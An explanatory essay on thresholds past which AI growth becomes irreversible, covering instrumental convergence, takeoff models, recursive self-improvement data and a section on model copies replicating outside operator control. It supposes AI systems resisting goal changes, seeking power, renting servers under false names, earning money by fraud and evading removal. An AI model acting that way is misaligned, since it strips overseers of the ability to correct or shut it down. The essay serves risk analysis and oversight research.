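# Points of no return in the expansion of an optimising AI system

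## What a point of no return is, and how growth can cross one

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent or reverse an outcome, whether or not it has happened yet. Most discussions of it concern an AI system that expands without limit. The best-known example comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In the example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It converts first all of Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to alter the goal.

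The argument depends on the system being an optimising agent, one that chooses actions by how far they advance a goal, and on that goal having no built-in point at which the system has enough. Bostrom picked paperclips because they are arbitrary, and nothing here depends on them.

### Why many goals would favour acquiring resources

A paperclip maker would acquire steel, energy and factories because it needs them to make paperclips. The stronger claim is that agents with quite different goals would acquire them too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from the view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can infer a very capable agent's goal from its capability alone. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations,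 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one such aim, because an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this argument to a chess-playing robot, which develops subgoals of getting more computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* compares a superintelligence that maximises paperclips with one that maximises diamonds and one that only has to keep a single button pressed. Each would do better with more matter and energy, and with nobody able to interfere.

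A modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check has less benefit than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing by acquiring more resources, and no other action has a higher expected value, it keeps acquiring them.

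None of this requires an urge, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because failing to would get in the way of most other things they want.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents would therefore pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He grants that training may leave AI systems with somewhat wrong goals, but finds no existing example of goals nearly as wrong as the argument for disempowerment requires. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence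 whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. A reply in conversation is weak evidence about how an agent would act with real power, but it does count against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people meant.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, and draws its utility function at random to represent an outsider's ignorance of its goals. On this model he finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. The claim has limited predictive value, because an outsider who does not know the agent's goals often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining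 absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad could reply that developers do not choose goals at random. Still, if Tarsney is right, the argument is stronger the closer an agent is to being unstoppable.

A factory that builds factories multiplies in the same way whether a misaligned agent or a profitable company runs it. The outcome of this dispute therefore doesn't change the arithmetic of expansion, but it does affect whether anyone would need to stop the growth and whether the system would resist.

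### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks and a slow one lasts years. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead defines fast as minutes to days, moderate as months or years, and slow as decades or centuries. Researchers still dispute whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden, but even *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which argues against a fast takeoff, concedes that existing institutions would have effectively no time to impede or check the system if the change took days or hours.

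Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, place it in a chain of events: people build an AI that can improve itself, it takes off, one or more superintelligences result, they gain the advantage, and they use it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without committing themselves to the view, that gaining the advantage is not yet a catastrophe, and they leave open that someone might deter a superintelligence from using it. If nobody could, the point of no return would come when the system gained the advantage, and the harm would follow later.

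It can be hard to tell whether a lead was decisive, even afterwards. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), JoshuaFox suggested that the United States may have had a decisive lead in the first year of the atomic bomb. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities. In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the one thing it was good at suddenly became what mattered most. He thought the same shift would not matter much if it happened slowly, and he considered the sudden version not too likely.

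### Sudden, irreversible and unnoticed changes

Pilots use "point of no return" for the place on a route beyond which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to fly back to where it took off. Nothing noticeable changes on board when the aircraft passes it, but a pilot with a map and a fuel gauge can work out where it is before departure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, has argued that the corresponding moment for AI could come well before any takeover.

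The aircraft case helps to distinguish three properties that people often confuse. A change can be sudden, it can be irreversible, and it can go unnoticed until it is too late to prevent. In everyday life, each of these can occur without the others.

- When a circuit breaker trips, the house goes dark at once. Everybody notices, and somebody flips the switch back.
- A candle burns down slowly and in full view, and nobody can unburn it.
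- A bicycle tyre with a slow puncture loses air over several days. The rider finds it flat on the morning of a journey, and a patch and a pump put it right.

Bostrom describes all three properties in his 2003 essay, but in different events. The sudden event is the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he thought might take "days rather than years". He also described a "false utopia" that people today would judge desirable, but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. That loss could be very gradual, and it would go unnoticed because it looks like success.

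### How a smooth change produces an abrupt result

A threshold is a value at which a small further change alters how the whole system behaves. The simplest case relevant to expansion is a process in which each unit produces, on average, k new units in the next round. The units might be neutrons in a reactor, cases of influenza, or machines that build machines. If the process starts with one unit, the following rounds produce on average k, k², k³ and so on.

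If k is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the sum of all rounds is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.95, the total is 20 units, including the original, and the process then dies out. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. At k = 1.05, the number of new units per round doubles about every 14 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.05). In the hundredth round after the start, the process produces an average of 0.006 units at k = 0.95 and about 131 at k = 1.05.

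| k | What one starting unit leads to |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 units in total |
| 0.90 | 10 units in total |
| 0.95 | 20 units in total |
| 0.99 | 100 units in total |
| 1.00 | one new unit every round, indefinitely |
| 1.01 | output doubles about every 70 rounds |
| 1.05 | output doubles about every 14 rounds |
| 1.10 | output doubles about every 7 rounds |

So k can rise gradually while the eventual result changes from a small finite number to unlimited growth. This is hard to detect early. After five rounds, the process that will die out is producing 0.77 units a round and the one that will grow without limit is producing 1.28, a gap that random variation could easily hide.

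The value of k also doesn't determine how long growth takes. Fourteen rounds take two weeks if a round lasts a day and fourteen years if it lasts a year. k can also fall back below 1 after rising above it, so crossing 1 is not in itself a point of no return. During an epidemic, for example, people stay at home or get vaccinated, each case leads to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak shrinks. The point of no return comes later, when nobody can push k back below 1, or when the process has already done something that stopping it would not undo.

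*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of feedback that is far too weak to matter. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. A 10% gain has produced a further gain of 0.05%, which corresponds roughly to a k of 0.005. The match is only rough because a faster search engine stays faster, whereas a unit in the model reproduces only once. *Superintelligence 6* suggests that for the feedback to be strong, Google would have to organise its employees' thoughts, drive their cars and so on, and improve all of these at once.

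### Growth that is steady, accelerating or limited

The same guide gives Bostrom's equation for a takeoff, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Different assumptions about these two terms produce different curves for intelligence over time.

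Growth is exponential if the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its own level x, while the difficulty stays constant. Then dx/dt = rx, and every doubling takes the same time, as with money in a savings account. KatjaGrace asked why anyone should expect steady growth from investment but an abrupt explosion from intelligence. A reader, SilentCal, replied that modern economic growth looks steady only from inside the modern economy, and would look explosive to a premodern society. An exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly takes off, so whether the growth seems sudden depends on how its doubling time compares with how fast the people watching can act.

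If improvement also gets easier as the system improves, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/x, then dx/dt = ax² and each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, the third takes two and a half, and the whole infinite series fits into twenty years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before year twenty. Until it does, most of the growth happens near the end, and someone who extrapolates from the first doubling will be badly wrong about when the system reaches a much higher level.

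The third possibility is that difficulty rises as x approaches some limit K. A standard form is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), which gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at first, steepest at half the limit, and then flat. When x is at 1% of the limit, growth still runs at 99% of the exponential rate, so it is almost impossible to tell from early measurements where the limit lies. Every real expansion ends in some version of this curve. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that even an agent that sends probes to other galaxies eventually stops gaining new resources, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. A limit protects people only if it lies below the level at which they lose control.

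### Four questions for each case

Proposed points of no return range from self-reinforcing AI research to probes travelling to other stars. The same four questions apply to each.

1. What quantity crosses what value? For a chain reaction the answer is k and 1. If nobody can name a quantity and a value, nobody can check whether the crossing has occurred.
2. How sudden is the crossing? The useful measure is calendar time, set against the time that a company, a government or a group of governments needs to respond.
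3. What makes it irreversible, and for whom? Physics may rule out a reversal, or an opponent may prevent one. A company that can no longer shut down its own system may still have a government that can.
4. How much warning would there be? That depends on whether anyone can measure the quantity before it reaches the critical value, and on whether the reading would look different from a false alarm.

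## AI research that sustains its own acceleration

AI systems already help people build better AI systems. The first proposed threshold is the point at which this help becomes strong enough to keep progress speeding up, even if nobody adds more researchers or computers.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and "the intelligence of man would be ...".

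"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument includes no assumption about how much better each machine would be. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. He and Nate Soares set out the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adding a little more uranium raises k, here the number of new neutrons per neutron, smoothly past one, and the reaction runs away.

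The comparison with a chain reaction is slightly misleading below the threshold. A chain reaction with k below one dies out, whereas AI research with weak feedback continues because people keep doing it. If its inputs don't grow, though, its percentage growth rate falls.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of nine economists, define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power ("compute") for training. They avoid Yudkowsky's term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

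Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1% and outside inputs stay the same. If E is constant, then dA/dt = cAᴱ, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

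| E | Length of the fifth doubling | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 months | growth rate falls quickly |
| 0.9 | 16 months | growth rate falls slowly |
| 1.0 | 12 months | steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 9 months | accelerates; all doublings fit into about 15 years |
| 1.5 | 3 months | accelerates; all doublings fit into about 3.4 years |

As with k, it is hard to detect when E crosses 1, because the second doubling takes 12.9 months at E = 0.9 and 11.2 months at E = 1.1. Whether the change feels sudden depends on how far E rises above 1.

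Part of E comes from how each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone leaves E well below 1, so firms have to keep adding research effort to hold the pace steady. AI adds a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms. If the direct effect contributed 0.4 and the loop 0.3, the total would be 0.7 and growth would fade, but if the loop contributed more than 0.6, growth would accelerate. So an AI that can do all the research doesn't guarantee Good's explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Growth could also start to accelerate while people still do part of the work.

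E can also rise above 1 for a while and fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even making it infinitely efficient only cuts the total to 50, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent's gains may shrink once it has found the improvements it can make, just as the robot's may shrink once it has picked the apples it can reach.

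More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, so capabilities could keep rising after the easy algorithmic gains run out. But the acceleration might stay narrow. AI could become very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without improving as quickly at messier ones. An AI company would notice a narrow acceleration at once, but this alone would not give a system the abilities it needs to escape human control.

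### Chimpanzees, humans and missing pieces

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will "probably" cross a critical threshold, and their main evidence is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same major parts, and no human brain contains a special engineering module. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. AI models often grow by a factor of three or four. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about a thousandfold increase over GPT-2 in four years.

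This is a single case, and brain volume is not the same as parameter count. The thousandfold growth also provides some evidence against a nearby threshold, since measured capability has followed training compute fairly smoothly across many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they expect smooth measurements before a threshold. Nobody knows what allowed humans to cross theirs. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough. AI might similarly lack one piece, such as long-term memory, and improve abruptly when a developer supplies it.

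An AI agent's success rate on research tasks can rise sharply without any jump in its underlying ability. Take a task with ten steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Progress could also accelerate through a feedback loop in which AIs build smarter AIs that build smarter ones still.

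Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. They say this conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly, and does not depend on thresholds. Thresholds matter to them because, if there may be one ahead, waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything could leave almost no time to respond.

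Paul Christiano accepts that runaway self-improvement is possible but thinks a gradual climb is more likely (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*). He expects AI to become incrementally more useful for AI research, which could give people a chance to intervene before systems become dangerously capable. One reason to expect a gradual climb is that a company will probably have an AI that speeds up its research by a tenth before it has one that doubles the speed, and it will use the weaker AI straight away. This partial help brings later improvements forward, so less is left to change when automation becomes complete.

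This weakens the chimpanzee comparison. Natural selection did not select for engineering ability, so that ability could appear as a by-product once several traits happened to combine. AI companies test for the abilities they want and pay for small gains in them. A long-hidden missing piece is therefore less likely, but still possible, because progress on the ten-step task would look like failure until near the end.

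Progress that starts gradually can still become rapid, as it does at E = 1.5, so Christiano's view is reassuring only if someone uses the early period to prepare.

### How much a better mind can speed up discovery

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that self-improvement past the critical point would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk challenges the idea that catastrophe would soon follow. He breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks.

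1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest fast.
4. It turns its knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe, also fast.
5. Its control and knowledge together make it competent to cause one.
6. It misuses that competence fast.

These conditions are jointly sufficient, and Luuk allows that a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident. The chain begins with a superintelligence already running, so it is more about how soon power would follow an intelligence explosion than about whether the explosion would happen.

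Luuk then asks how much intelligence helps with the third condition. In his model an agent picks one hypothesis at a time and tests it. With probability b it recognises the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and the random pick is productive with probability r, the share of productive hypotheses in the pool. Its chance of success per test is therefore b + (1 − b)r. An agent with b₁ is faster than one with b₂ by the factor

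M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

With b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, if half of all hypotheses are productive, M = 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because even a poor chooser does well. M rises to about 4.8 if one in ten is productive, and to about 8.3 if one in a hundred is. As r, the productive share, approaches zero, M approaches but never exceeds b₁/b₂ = 9.

The cap follows from the formula, but its value depends on b₂. If the weaker agent recognises the right hypothesis 0.9% of the time instead of 10%, the cap is 100, and at 0.09% it is 1,000. Nobody knows b₂ for human scientists working on the discoveries that would matter, so we can't conclude from the formula that a superintelligence would be only nine times faster.

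Luuk also simulated agents that search for discoveries among many false leads, where some discoveries become testable only after others. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time on average in a physical domain and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test lasts 100 units and a digital test lasts one. The agent needed roughly nine tests in each domain, so the physical search would take at least about nine months if each test took a month, or nine days if each took a day.

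The most important assumption is that a better mind can neither shorten a test nor avoid one. Luuk accepts that a superintelligence might invent quicker experiments, but replies that any new method has to pass its own tests first. That is true, but the agent has to validate a method only once and benefits each time it uses it afterwards. If the second of nine tests validated an instrument that cut each later test from 100 units to 10, the total would fall from 900 units to 270.

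Some tests might also be unnecessary. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, so reasoning alone did not settle the matter. But an agent that wants a working device can act on a good theory without meeting scientists' standard of proof, though it still has to test the device. A real experiment can also settle many hypotheses at once, whereas each test in the model settles only one. Luuk treats richer experiments as a constant-factor saving, but a factor of ten would cut nine months to less than one. Luuk is right that running tests in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the last, but the simulated agent runs all its tests in sequence, and independent ones could run at the same time.

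His result on institutional checks is more useful. When he added ten points in the digital domain at which an agent had to wait for authorisation, the time to finish rose from 10.5 units to 51.5 for the agent with b = 0.9, and from 90 to 146 for the agent with b = 0.1. The checks slowed the stronger agent proportionally more because it had so little wasted time to begin with, but it still finished in about a third of the time the weaker agent took.

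The model is less reassuring about the feedback loop in AI research than about physical technology. No agent in it gets better at choosing hypotheses during a run. Luuk argues that discoveries which open up further discoveries represent self-improvement in miniature, but that leaves out a rise in b, the disputed part of Good's argument. AI experiments also run mostly on computers, where Luuk accepts that trial and error can be fast. A shortage of compute can slow them, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If better AI researchers need many more experiments to make progress, compute could become the bottleneck.

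### What the laboratories have measured

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much AI must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that effort must double for every doubling of efficiency just to keep the pace steady. In a self-sustaining loop, AI must supply that extra effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each one-point gain must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

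Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by about 1.5, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

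This calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4.4% per point. But it lists an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

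Much of the uncertainty comes from relying on what employees say about their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after the Anthropic model in the survey, calls the evidence on research acceleration extremely limited. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a similar staff survey in an Anthropic risk report and found little evidence about risk in it, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Counting code avoids self-assessment, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's contributors, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

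OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents can finish research tasks on their own. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are internal estimates, and OpenAI describes people as still central to the work.

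A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible allows a comparison of human and AI contributions. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. That fits the apple-picking account, although the models started after people had taken the easiest gains.

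The strongest evidence of acceleration, newer than the economists' calculation, is an 11-week assessment that METR published in November 2026, drawing on confidential research and unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before its stock market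 flotation.

If the 80% figure is right, AI help alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is a large effect, but acceleration would sustain itself only if each further gain in capability raised the pace again with no growth in other inputs, and AI companies keep adding to theirs. Wen (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature. Systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but the published studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The studies do not rule it out either, and the two economists who wrote for METR say they cannot exclude a rapid and extended acceleration.

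### Whether switching off the computers would undo it

The start of an intelligence explosion is a separate event from the loss of control over AI systems, although Hastings-Woodhouse describes it as a point of no return, at which people who lose control can never regain it. When E passes 1, a growth rate starts to rise, but the process still depends on chips and electricity that somebody can turn off. AI companies paused some training in 2026, which shows that stopping is at least possible. Opposition to the industry can also limit its growth. Local resistance helped end at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

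A shutdown could halt the growth, but much of what the growth had produced would remain. The trained models would still exist as files, and researchers would still know the algorithms. If a company had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, anyone who had the method could resume the work with fewer machines.

The operators would also have to act in time. Luuk argues that in a fast takeoff no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system raised it. Cutting the power avoids this difficulty, but somebody still has to notice the danger and decide to do it. Suppose the first doubling took 12 months, and the operators see the danger just as the eighth begins but need three months to agree. At E = 1.1, the eighth doubling alone takes more than seven months, so efficiency would rise little before they acted. At E = 1.5, it would double almost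 exactly five times in those three months, a 32-fold rise.

Deciding to stop is harder because a company that stops alone gives up its lead, and a rival may carry on with the same research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. At the same time, OpenAI was describing how it used AI to speed up its research. Anthropic also uses AI to build its next models, though it warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

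The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, two prominent opponents in this debate, differ mainly on how much time there would be and whether people could recover from a mistake. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the arguments the two made in podcast interviews. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry and countermeasures to follow, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance.

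When the loop runs inside a laboratory, the off switch supports LeCun's position as long as the operators are willing to use it and every copy of the system runs on computers they control.

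## Copies running outside their operators' control

A trained AI model is a set of files, mainly its weights (also called parameters), and it can run on any suitable computer that has a copy of them. An off switch stops only the computers it is connected to, so copies on other computers keep running. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without its developer's help. The proposed threshold is the point at which new copies appear faster than people remove existing ones.

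A copy that has escaped its developer's control may still be under someone else's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition of a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". If a copy rents a server from a cloud company under a false name, the developer can't switch it off, but the cloud company can once it discovers who the customer is.

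### What a copy would need

METR treats "rogue replication" as one of two developments that would probably have to come before a serious risk of AI takeover. The other is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR defines rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut them down. These resources are mostly computing power and the money to pay for it.

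The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for these abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, installing the model on it and keeping access to it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so obtaining them is no obstacle. AISI cites outside estimates that these open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

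METR's definition suggests that a population of copies could grow if copies that earn more than they spend use the surplus to pay for new ones. Suppose a copy earns $600 a day from online work or fraud, and its server costs $500 a day. If setting up a new copy costs $6,000, the original needs 60 days to save enough, and the population doubles every 60 days. If each copy's earnings fall by 10%, its surplus drops from $100 to $40 a day and each doubling takes 150 days. If earnings fall below $500 a day, a copy can't pay for its server.

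Each copy's earnings might well fall as the copies multiply, because they would compete for the same work. They would also compete with the developer if it sells access to the same model at close to the cost of running it. To earn a surplus, a copy might have to commit fraud or take on work that the developer's own service refuses, and both attract attention.

### Births against removals

Let n be the number of running copies, g the daily rate at which they produce new ones, and d the daily rate at which people remove them. Then

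dn/dt = (g − d)n.

Nobody has measured either rate, so these numbers are illustrative. If copies double every 60 days without opposition, g is ln 2 / 60, or about 1.16% a day. If people remove 1% of the copies each day, the population still doubles about every 15 months. If they remove 1.3%, it halves about every 16 months.

| Share of copies removed each day | What 10,000 copies become after a year |
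|---|---|
| 0% | about 678,000 |
| 1% | about 17,600 |
| 1.16% | about 10,000 |
| 1.3% | about 5,900 |
| 2% | about 460 |
| 5% | probably none |

Each copy makes an average of g/d new copies before somebody removes it, where g is the daily copying rate and d is the daily removal rate. This average is 1.16 if people remove 1% of copies a day and 0.89 if they remove 1.3%. The number of copies grows only if the average is above 1, which is the same threshold as k = 1 in a nuclear chain reaction.

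Getting below the threshold is much easier than removing every copy. At a removal rate of 1.3% a day, 10,000 copies would take about 17 years to dwindle to one. At 5% a day they would take about eight months.

The equation describes averages, and a small population can die out by luck. If people remove 1% of copies a day and each copy's fate is independent of the others', a single escaped copy and all its descendants would die out about 87% of the time, even though the population is above the threshold. Ten escaped copies and their descendants would all die out about 24% of the time, and fifty would do so less than 0.1% of the time. An escape by one copy would therefore be far less dangerous than a simultaneous escape by fifty. The fates of real copies wouldn't be independent, though, because identical copies have identical weaknesses, and a method that finds one of them may find most of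 them.

The equation also assumes that removals keep pace with the population, which would be hard for investigators with a fixed number of staff. If they can remove at most 100 copies a day, then with the same g, a population of fewer than about 8,700 copies shrinks to nothing, while a larger one grows at an increasing rate despite the removals. This threshold is closer to a real point of no return than g = d is, because delay alone can carry the population past it. Even so, doubling the investigators' capacity would double the threshold.

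Investigators would find it hard to know which side of the threshold the population was on, because they would see only the copies they removed. If they removed 100 copies a day, that could be 1% of a growing population of 10,000 or 5% of a collapsing population of 2,000.

### What would raise or lower the two rates

The growth rate g depends mainly on how much a copy can earn and how much its computing costs. More capable models could earn more, and more efficient ones could run on cheaper machines. A shortage of chips would make them more expensive to rent and slow growth. The population can't grow at 1.16% a day forever, because the number of suitable chips is finite and copies would have to outbid other customers for them.

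The removal rate d depends on companies and governments. Cloud providers can check who their customers are, banks can block suspicious payments, and police can seize machines. A copy would look for the providers with the loosest checks, so cooperation between countries matters more than how strict any one country is.

False positives limit d. A cloud provider might have a million customers, 1,000 of which are copies of a rogue system. A check that catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would find 900 copies and cut off about 10,000 innocent customers. The provider might tolerate that in an emergency, but would be unlikely to run such a check every day on suspicion alone. The trade-off gets worse if the copies behave like ordinary customers.

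### What the tests have found

AISI's replication tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI reports results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI ran these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from the outside world. Where possible, it simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. It tested the parts of the task separately and did not ask any model to do the whole task. A model that fails at the parts probably can't replicate, but one that succeeds at all of them might still fail to put them together.

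AISI judged in its report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. A real attempt would also have to get through every stage undetected. As with the ten-step research task, the probabilities multiply, so a 60% chance at each of four stages gives a 13% chance overall. This is a rough guide at best, since the stages aren't equally hard and a system that fails undetected can try again.

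The tests could also understate what models can do. In AISI's separate tests of hacking skills, staff raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points just by giving it better tools and instructions. AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its replication scores measure whether a model can do the tasks testers set, not whether it would choose to.

METR reached a similar judgement by a different method. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete software tasks that take humans 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time. Extrapolating aggressively from past progress, it put the worst case at about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which it still considered too short for rogue replication. METR expected that a system hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable than a benchmark requires. Earlier agents that solved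 hour-long programming problems had still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

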